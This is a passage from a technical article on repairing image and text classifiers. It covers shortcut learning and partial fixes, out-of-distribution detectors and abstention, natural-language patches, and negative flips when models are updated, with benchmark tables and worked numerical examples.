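The smaller differences are less certain. The supplement to *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* reports a test set of 500 pictures, so only about 125 have a misleading object and a matching background. A rise from 11.2 to 13.3 could easily be chance, but a rise to 26.9 is too large for that. Every partial repair did reduce the loss on pictures where both cues misled.

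Which shortcut Just Train Twice corrected for depended on how long the first network trained. After one pass through the data, the network's answers matched the background 82.6% of the time and the object 60.6% of the time, so its mistakes were mostly pictures with a misleading background. After two passes, its answers matched each about 71% of the time. Li and colleagues conclude that no single stopping point exposes both shortcuts well, because the network learns them at different times.

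Their other test, ImageNet-W, concerns a shortcut that was already in the ImageNet training data. Many of the training photos in the category "carton" have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, apparently the names of carton factories or their staff. None of the carton photos in ImageNet's test set has one. Li and colleagues laid a transparent Chinese watermark over every test photo. ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points.

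The average drop across the models Li and colleagues tested was 10.7 points. Versions of CLIP lost fewer than five points, but they too recognised cartons better when the watermark was there. Li and colleagues found watermarked cartons in one of the collections used to train CLIP.

They also retrained ResNet-50's last layer on edited photos. Repainting the photos in random styles, to make the network less dependent on texture, increased the watermark's effect on cartons from 30 points to 36. Replacing the backgrounds increased it by the same amount. This is weak evidence that the edits made the network rely more on the watermark. ImageNet's test set has 50 photos per category, so six points is three photos, and the watermark's effect on overall accuracy hardly changed.

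SWAG, a large model pretrained on 3.6 billion Instagram pictures, provides stronger evidence. After Li and colleagues fitted a new last layer for ImageNet, it classified drawings and other unusual renderings of objects much more accurately than an ordinary network of the same design. But swapping backgrounds between categories lowered its accuracy by 10.4 points, compared with 5.4 for the ordinary network.

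### A separate last layer for each shortcut

Li and colleagues' own remedy, Last Layer Ensemble, gives a network several last layers that share the same features. One trains on unedited pictures, and each of the others trains on pictures edited to disrupt one shortcut, for example by swapping the background. A small additional classifier learns to recognise which of these kinds of picture a given picture most resembles. To classify a new picture, the network combines the last layers' predictions, giving the most weight to the layer trained on the most similar kind.

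With this method, a misleading background lowered accuracy on UrbanCars by 2.1 points, a misleading object by 2.7, and both together by 5.9. On ImageNet, the method reduced the network's dependence on all three shortcuts. The watermark lowered accuracy by 6 points instead of 25, but altered textures still lowered it by 61, down from 69.

The method needs no label for the background or object in each picture, but the developer has to know which shortcuts exist and how to edit them. Li and colleagues left unknown shortcuts to later work. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out that a good result on a test for known shortcuts doesn't show that a classifier now uses the right features, because it may now rely on a shortcut that nobody has tested.

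### Why a partial fix can backfire

*MiMu* (2025), which tested a repair for several shortcuts in transformers, still described the effects of interactions between shortcuts as unknown. Alavi's theory offers an explanation of them for simple classifiers that add up the evidence from each cue. In one version of the theory, a cue that matches the label a fraction *p* of the time gets a weight of ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), so more reliable cues count for more. The classifier adds the weights of the cues that point to the right label, subtracts the weights of those that point to the wrong one, and is right if the total is above zero.

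In an invented set of car photos, the car's shape predicts the label 85% of the time, the background 95% and a nearby object 93%, each independently of the others. Their weights are 1.73, 2.94 and 2.59. A developer then balances the background so that it matches the label only half the time in training, which reduces its weight to zero. The table gives the totals for photos in which the shape predicts the correct label.

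| Misleading cues | Before the fix | Background balanced | Background and object balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.27 | 4.32 | 1.73 |
| Background | 1.38 | 4.32 | 1.73 |
| Object | 2.09 | −0.85 | 1.73 |
| Both | −3.80 | −0.85 | 1.73 |

Balancing the background makes the classifier wrong whenever the object suggests the wrong class. Before the fix, the shape and the background together outweighed a misleading object. Afterward, the object is the best remaining cue, and the shape alone can't outweigh it.

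The effect on overall accuracy depends on where the developer uses the classifier. The next table includes photos in which the shape is misleading. In the table, "random" means that a cue matches the label half the time.

| Conditions in use | Before the fix | Background balanced | Background and object balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 98% | 93% | 85% |
| Random background | 89% | 93% | 85% |
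| Random object | 90% | 50% | 85% |
| Both random | 68% | 50% | 85% |

The partial fix helps if only the background changes. If the object changes too, the fix reduces accuracy to chance, and the original classifier does better. Balancing both shortcuts leaves shape as the only cue, so accuracy is 85% in all conditions, which is 13 points lower than the original classifier's accuracy in the original conditions.

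As Alavi's theory requires, the partial fix doesn't reduce accuracy on the worst group, which is photos with two misleading cues and an informative shape. But the classifier gets all of these photos wrong both before and after the partial fix, so its accuracy on them could not have fallen. The total for that group rises from −3.80 to −0.85 but stays below zero.

A partial fix is enough if the shape outweighs all the remaining shortcuts combined. If the object predicted the label only 80% of the time, its weight would be 1.39, and balancing the background alone would be enough for the shape to determine the prediction.

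Alavi also calculated what share of the edits can be faulty, meaning that they accidentally change the car itself, before the classifier misclassifies some group. With the weaker object and only the background balanced, the limit is about 7%. With both cues balanced, it is 50%.

### Testing the theory on neural networks

Neural networks are more complicated than these simple classifiers, so Alavi tested whether they change in the same direction. (Alavi discloses that AI tools helped draft the proofs and run the experiments.) The test used pictures of cats and dogs with a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint pattern, each matching the label 95% of the time. Ordinary training gave 99.2% accuracy on similar pictures and 0% on the worst group.

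Alavi retrained the network five times with each possible combination of the four shortcuts balanced. The theory correctly predicted the direction of 97.6% of the changes in group accuracy that were too large to be chance. Accuracy fell by an average of 32.7 points when the newly balanced shortcut had been helping and another shortcut still misled the network. Balancing all four raised worst-group accuracy to about 71%, close to the 73% that seemed achievable from the animals alone.

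One prediction was that balancing a shortcut would not affect groups in which the only misleading shortcuts were balanced ones, but these groups lost 8.5 points. Alavi's explanation is that some of the animals were hard to recognise and the network had been using the shortcuts to classify them correctly.

In another experiment, Alavi added four more shortcuts and balanced only the original four. Accuracy fell by 42.4 points on pictures in which only the new shortcuts were misleading, so training the network to ignore some irrelevant marks had not taught it to ignore such marks in general.

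The effect was much smaller on photographs of birds with two shortcuts, a background and a watermark. Balancing the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures in which only the watermark was misleading, and balancing the watermark lowered it from 91.9% to 86.2% on pictures in which only the background was. Worst-group accuracy still rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with the background balanced, and to 98.2% with both balanced. The network had already trained on ImageNet, so it probably began with features useful for recognizing birds. The partial fix was worthwhile in this case, so the drop to 50% in the car example looks like an extreme case.

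### Finding the shortcuts automatically

All these repairs need someone to name the shortcut, a step Alavi also tried to automate. A vision-language model describes pictures the classifier gets wrong and pictures it gets right with high confidence, and a language model turns the differences into guesses such as "the background matters". The program then edits the part of the picture named in the guess and measures how much the classifier's output changes.

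When the program could choose from a library of ready-made edits, worst-group accuracy reached 93.5% on Waterbirds and 94.1% on UrbanCars, higher than with any method that used group labels in the same comparison. But the library contained the right edits for each test, which a developer would not normally have.

When an image generator made the edits, the results were 80.0% and 72.0%, better than ordinary training (74.1% and 20.0%) but worse than refitting the last layer with group labels. The generated edits didn't help on the celebrity photos. Alavi thinks the editing is the weak point, since only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits changed the background from one type to the other. Image editors may well improve, but a developer would still have to check that each edit changed the background and left the object alone.

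### Deliberate distortions

People can also alter an image on purpose, often too slightly for anyone to notice, so that a classifier mislabels it. Developers can defend against this with adversarial training, which means training the classifier on altered images with the correct labels. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, found that training against one kind of distortion often gave little protection against others, and sometimes made the classifier more vulnerable to them. A classifier trained against several kinds at once resisted each kind less well than one trained against that kind alone.

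*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) proposed another way to train against several kinds of perturbation at once. It also warned that more thorough testing might lower the accuracies Tramèr and Boneh reported, since a defence can look strong when nobody has searched hard enough for images that defeat it.

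## Experiments: filters, abstention and model updates

Retraining can create new errors because it changes the weights used for every answer. A developer can instead leave the model unchanged and add a separate step, such as one that withholds the model's answer when an input looks unfamiliar or one that overrides the answer under a condition the developer has written down.

### Declining to answer

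The simplest way to detect unfamiliar inputs is to withhold a label when the classifier's highest score is below a cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.7, a photo that scores 0.6 for "cow" and 0.4 for "camel" gets no label. The developer can set the cut-off without any unfamiliar photos, for example by choosing one that lets through 95% of ordinary test photos. The method fails when an unfamiliar input gets a high score, as a photo of a llama may when the only labels are "cow" and "camel".

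Another method uses the features that the network's last layer turns into scores. The developer averages the features of the training pictures in each category, and the detector flags a new picture if its features are far from every average. It usually measures this with the Mahalanobis distance:

*d*(*x*, *c*) = (φ(*x*) − μ*c*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(*x*) − μ*c*)

Here φ(*x*) stands for the features of picture *x*, and μ*c* for their average in category *c*. The matrix Σ records how much each feature varies within a category and how the features vary together. A difference from the average counts for more in a feature that normally varies little. Suppose two features vary independently, with standard deviations of 1 and 10. Being 5 units from the average adds 5²/1² = 25 to the distance for the first feature, but only 5²/10² = 0.25 for the second. A llama's features might be far from those of both cows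 and camels even if its score for "camel" is 0.98.

In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) compared about 40 methods for detecting unfamiliar pictures, many of them on ImageNet classifiers. For these classifiers, the unfamiliar pictures came from categories outside ImageNet's 1,000. The "near" pictures are hard to tell from ImageNet's own, and the "far" ones, such as close-ups of textures, are easier. The table gives the AUC, which here is the chance that a detector ranks an unfamiliar picture as less familiar than a familiar one.

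| Detector | Near pictures | Far pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| ASH | 0.782 | 0.957 |

ASH changes some of the numbers inside the network before the network computes the scores. It did much better than the simple cut-off on far pictures but only slightly better on near ones. The Mahalanobis distance did worse than the cut-off on both.

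The gap between near and far arises partly because Zhang and colleagues sorted the ImageNet collections into those groups by how well detectors did on them. For a classifier of small photos in 100 categories, they sorted by content instead, and detection using the classifier's highest score was slightly better for near pictures (0.803) than for far ones (0.778).

A newer detector, which uses a vision-language model, still has more trouble with near pictures. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.842 on one of the near collections and 0.967 on textures. With the threshold set so that the detector classified 95% of either the familiar or the unfamiliar pictures correctly, it misclassified 60.9% of the other kind on the near collection and 18.2% on textures.

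A useful detector can still withhold many good answers when unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 photos are unfamiliar, and a detector rejects 40% of the unfamiliar photos and 5% of the familiar ones. It leaves 535 photos unlabelled, 495 of them familiar. The remaining 60 unfamiliar photos still get a wrong label.

### Detectors on medical and industrial images

The Mahalanobis distance does much better on images other than everyday photos. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 23 detectors on everyday photos, medical images and industrial inspection images. The table gives the average AUC in each field.

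| Detector | Everyday | Medical | Industrial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 0.815 | 0.578 | 0.731 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.808 | 0.835 | 0.953 |
| PRISM | 0.904 | 0.949 | 0.966 |

On endoscope video, using the classifier's highest score for each image to separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones gave an AUC of 0.400. This is worse than guessing, because the classifier tended to give the unfamiliar images higher scores.

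PRISM, the researchers' own method, combines features from early and late layers of the network. It finds the 512 main directions in which these features vary across the training pictures. For a new picture, it multiplies the Mahalanobis distance along those directions by a measure of the part of the picture's features that lies outside them. The early layers help because some unfamiliar images differ from the training pictures in simple visual properties that the last layers do not capture.

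These averages aren't comparable with OpenOOD's. For the Mahalanobis distance on ImageNet alone, Krumpl and colleagues report 0.898, far above both figures from Zhang and colleagues. Krumpl and colleagues also counted a third group of more extreme pictures, which probably explains part of the difference.

Detectors tuned on examples of unfamiliar inputs can work badly on other kinds of unfamiliar input. One that combines Mahalanobis distances from several layers scored 0.984 on the medical images but 0.544 on ImageNet. The best layer weights depended on which unfamiliar images the researchers used for tuning.

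Zhang and colleagues found something similar when they trained classifiers with unfamiliar pictures. For the 100-category classifier, one such method raised the AUC on near pictures from 0.803 to 0.883, probably because its extra training pictures resembled some of the near ones. Its AUC on far pictures was 0.814, lower than that of several methods that didn't train on unfamiliar pictures.

Detectors also flag familiar things in unfamiliar conditions. Zhang and colleagues expanded the set of familiar pictures with blurred and restyled photos of ImageNet's categories and with Recht and colleagues' second ImageNet test set. Most detectors' near AUC fell by more than 0.10, and the highest score's near AUC fell to 0.608. Zhang and colleagues consider this a fault, because a person would still recognise a blurry dog. But the classifier labelled only 54% of this expanded set correctly, so withholding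 some of those answers could be sensible. A developer who mainly wants fewer wrong labels learns more from counting the wrong and correct answers that a detector withholds than from measuring how well it separates familiar from unfamiliar categories.

*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) gives a finished model the option of not answering. It uses held-out images to set the threshold for abstaining, so as to limit how many correct answers the system loses. This can't introduce new wrong answers, because the system either gives the model's original answer or doesn't answer.

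### Written patches

A patch can correct an answer that a detector could only withhold. Suppose a classifier of restaurant reviews labels "The tacos were the bomb" as a complaint. The developer could add a rule that replaces "bomb" with "good" before the classifier reads the text, but the rule would also change a review that mentions a real bomb.

Murty, Manning and colleagues (2022), in *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches*, let developers write the correction as a sentence, such as "If food is described as bomb, then food is good". One added part of the network estimates the probability *g* that the condition holds for a review. Another computes a new score using the information in the patch. The system then mixes the new score with the original:

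final score = *g* × new score + (1 − *g*) × original score

If the original score for "positive" is 0.2 and the new one is 0.9, the final score is 0.865 when *g* is 0.95 and 0.235 when *g* is 0.05. When there are several patches, the system uses only the one with the highest *g*.

The researchers trained the added parts in advance on simple artificial sentences. Some contained made-up words such as "wug", whose meaning changed from one example to the next, so the network had to get the meaning from the patch. Developers could then add or delete patches without retraining the network.

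The researchers tested patches for slang on 1,784 real reviews containing words such as "bomb" and "dope". They also wrote 67 sentences that used the same words in their ordinary sense, which the patches should not affect.

| Fix | Accuracy on slang | Accuracy on ordinary uses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.1% | 100% |
| Text-matching rules | 91.9% | 88.1% |
| Patch text placed before the review | 85.2% | 70.1% |
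| Patches with the added network parts | 93.2% | 100% |

The text-matching rules corrected some of the classifier's errors on slang but introduced errors on sentences it had got right. The full system corrected more errors and caused no measurable increase in new ones, though 67 sentences are too few to rule out a small increase.

The patches also worked on wording that the developers had not listed. In simple test sentences, a patch about "food" correctly applied to a sentence about pizza and not to one about a waiter. A harder test used real reviews that praised the food and criticised the service, or the reverse, and patches specified which of the two should decide the label. The classifier gave the intended label for 80% of these reviews, up from 52%. On inputs where the patches didn't apply, they changed fewer than 1% of answers.

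Results were less consistent when the classifier had to decide whether a text described two people as married. Seven patches together raised its F1 score, which combines missed and false identifications, from 65.5 to 72.9. Used alone, six of the seven lowered the score, one of them to 49.4. The estimates of *g* were often too high, so a single patch changed answers for texts it didn't apply to. With all seven available, a more suitable patch usually had a higher *g* and was used instead. A developer who later deleted one of the seven could therefore cause the remaining patches to introduce errors.

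Even with all seven patches, in more than a quarter of the cases where the system corrected an answer, the patch it chose didn't actually apply. The preparatory training also lowered the F1 score to 61.4 before anyone added a patch.

Murty and colleagues compared their patches with training the model further on up to 128 labelled examples of the error. Further training needed more than 100 examples to match the seven marriage patches, or a single patch about star ratings. For slang, 16 examples were enough, but accuracy on the ordinary uses of the words fell considerably as the researchers added more. The model seems to have learned to treat "bomb" as positive regardless of context. Other researchers have developed methods that edit a network's weights to change a single fact, but Murty and colleagues did not test them.

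These experiments used T5-large, which is old and small by current standards. Newer language models follow instructions much better, so placing a patch before the text would probably work better now. A developer would still have to check whether the patch changes answers it shouldn't.

Patches also become harder to manage as they accumulate, as rules did for the engineers Shankar and colleagues interviewed. The system checks every patch against every input, so checking takes longer as patches are added. It also can't combine two patches. If one states that caviar is a food and another explains what "overpowering" means for caviar, the system will use only one.

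### Negative flips

When a developer replaces the whole model, the new version may be more accurate overall but fail on inputs that the old one got right. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) calls these failures *negative flips*. If an update raises accuracy on 10,000 inputs from 90% to 92%, errors fall from 1,000 to 800, but some of those 800 may be negative flips.

| | New model right | New model wrong |
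|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 8,700 | 300 |
| Old model wrong | 500 | 500 |

The update corrects 500 errors and adds 300, so the negative flip rate is 3% of all inputs and 300 of the new model's 800 errors are new to users. The two accuracy figures would be the same if the update had corrected 200 errors and added none.

Negative flips occur even when the design stays the same. Yan and colleagues trained the same network, ResNet-18, twice on ImageNet. Both versions had an error rate of about 30%, but on 6.44% of all test photos the first version was right and the second was wrong. If their errors had been independent, this share would have been about 21%, so the two versions shared many errors but far from all.

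Updating to a better network lowers the error rate but still introduces new errors. Replacing ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50 lowered the error rate from 30.24% to 25.85%. The update corrected errors on 9.28% of the photos but introduced new ones on 4.89%, a share called the negative flip rate. Even replacing AlexNet, a much weaker network, with ResNet-152 had a negative flip rate of about 3%.

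Updates that add categories can introduce even more new errors. Yan and colleagues trained one network on 500 categories and its replacement on 1,000, then tested both on photos from the original 500. On 8.05% of all the test photos, the new network was wrong where the old one had been right. Part of the reason is that the new network could also mistake a photo for one of the 500 added categories.

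### Reducing negative flips

Yan and colleagues' main remedy, focal distillation, trains the new network to match both the correct labels and the old network's outputs. Matching the old outputs counts six times as much on training pictures that the old network got right. When both networks were ResNet-18s, focal distillation cut the negative flip rate from 6.44% to 2.35% and raised the error rate by 0.18 percentage points.

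Matching the old network only on the pictures it got right worked badly, with a rate of 5.25%. Yan and colleagues argue that the new network has to learn the old one's behaviour from all the pictures to reproduce its correct answers. Learning from all of them also makes the new network copy some of the old one's mistakes, which reduces the number of corrections. The table shows this for the update from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50.

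| Method | New error rate | Newly wrong | Newly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 25.85% | 4.89% | 9.28% |
| Focal distillation | 26.32% | 2.90% | 6.82% |
| Ensembles of 16 networks | 22.20% | 1.64% | 5.51% |

For every 10,000 photos, focal distillation prevents 199 new errors but makes 246 fewer corrections. That tradeoff can be good if people have built other software, or their own habits, around the old model's correct answers, but it is bad if the update was meant to fix the old errors.

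The last row shows the results when the old and new networks are each replaced by an ensemble of 16 networks with averaged outputs. Averaging removes much of the variation caused by the random start of training. The ensembles had the fewest negative flips and the lowest error rate, but running them takes about 16 times as much computation, which Yan and colleagues consider impractical for large systems.

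### Users who had learned when to trust the old model

A negative flip does more damage when a person has learned to rely on the classifier's answer. Suppose a guard knows from experience that a gun detector mistakes umbrellas for rifles but is otherwise reliable. An update fixes this error, but the detector now mistakes tripods for rifles. The guard may keep dismissing alarms near umbrellas, even real ones, and may treat a tripod as a gun.

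Bansal and colleagues tested how model updates affect the people who use a classifier in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019). Participants worked with a classifier for 150 rounds and learned when to follow its advice. After 75 rounds, the researchers replaced it with a version that was right 85% of the time instead of 80%. The participants' results improved if the new version made no new kinds of error. If it introduced new kinds, their results got worse, even though the classifier was more accurate.

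The experiment is good evidence that people's expectations matter, but the participants had only 75 rounds to adjust. Performance settled again after the disruption, so some of the harm may be temporary. In a job where errors are rare, however, a person might need months to notice that the errors have changed.

Bansal and colleagues also simulated updates in three high-stakes fields and found that training on more data could make a classifier more accurate but incompatible with the old one. To reduce this problem, they penalised the new model more heavily during training for mistakes that the old one had not made. As with focal distillation, this can reduce accuracy. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapted the penalty to each user to better balance compatibility and accuracy, but the benefit varied widely between users.

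### Updates to language models

Developers who use a language model as a classifier have the same problem when they move to a new version. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied five updates of openly available models with 7 to 9 billion weights. One of their tests used 3,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro for each update. The model chooses each answer from a fixed list, as a classifier does.

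| Update | Change in accuracy (points) | Correct answers lost | Lost answers as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | +2.1 | 29.3% | 12.2% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | −0.6 | 29.1% | 9.2% |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | +1.8 | 28.3% | 7.8% |
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | +8.2 | 27.4% | 9.1% |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | +14.2 | 24.7% | 7.2% |

Every update lost about a quarter or more of the old model's correct answers. The losses hardly depended on how much accuracy improved, so a developer couldn't have estimated them from the published scores. (Yan and colleagues' rates correspond to the last column.)

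The losses are probably larger than on a typical labelling task because these questions were hard. The old models answered only 28% to 42% of them correctly, and some of those answers must have been lucky guesses that a new version could easily get wrong. The researchers also had the models answer without reasoning first. On easier arithmetic problems, where the models worked through the steps, four of the five updates lost less than 9% of the correct answers. The largest current models may lose fewer correct answers, but the researchers didn't test them.

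A developer could keep the old model and send it the inputs on which the new one is most likely to have got worse, but those inputs are hard to identify. On MMLU-Pro, the new model's low confidence predicted negative flips well among questions the old model had answered correctly, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.85. In deployment, the developer doesn't know which questions those are. Across all questions, the AUC fell to between 0.59 and 0.63, because the new model also has low confidence on questions that both models get wrong.

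Sheng and Lu tried sending the riskiest 10% of inputs to the old model in three cases, all arithmetic or programming tasks. Only one case had a clear net gain, of about three more correct answers on a test of 164 programming problems (1.8 percentage points). In the other two, using the old model lost as many correct answers as it restored, or slightly more. They also chose the warning signs after seeing the results, so a developer choosing in advance might do worse.

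### What to test before releasing a patch

A developer needs two collections of inputs to test a patch. The first contains variants of the reported case, including some that the patch should not affect. For the slang patch, these are new reviews that call food "the bomb" and sentences about real bombs. Without the sentences about real bombs, the text-matching rules would have appeared to work.

The second is a fixed set of inputs that the old system handled correctly. The developer runs both versions on it and checks every answer that changed, because overall accuracy can hide hundreds of negative flips. By the same calculation as for the gun detector's false alarms, the developer needs about 3,000 inputs with no negative flips to be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000.

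A retrained network will rarely pass such a strict test, since even training the same network again produces negative flips. Comparing the retrained network with a copy trained without the new examples shows roughly how many of the flips are due to the fix. The developer also has to decide which flips are unacceptable. For example, a gun detector that no longer raises alarms over umbrellas still shouldn't be released if it now misses one kind of pistol.

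Developers need to retest filters whenever the model beneath them changes. Zhang and colleagues found that training ImageNet classifiers on altered photos changed how well ASH worked. One kind of alteration raised its near AUC from 0.782 to 0.822, while another lowered its far AUC from 0.957 to 0.922. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) studies this effect across 21 detectors and 56 versions of ResNet-50 trained in different ways. A cut-off that let through 95% of familiar photos before an update may let through a very different share afterwards.

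The developer should run both collections through the whole product as well as the classifier, because an update can disrupt an older part of the software, as a Waymo update did with school buses.
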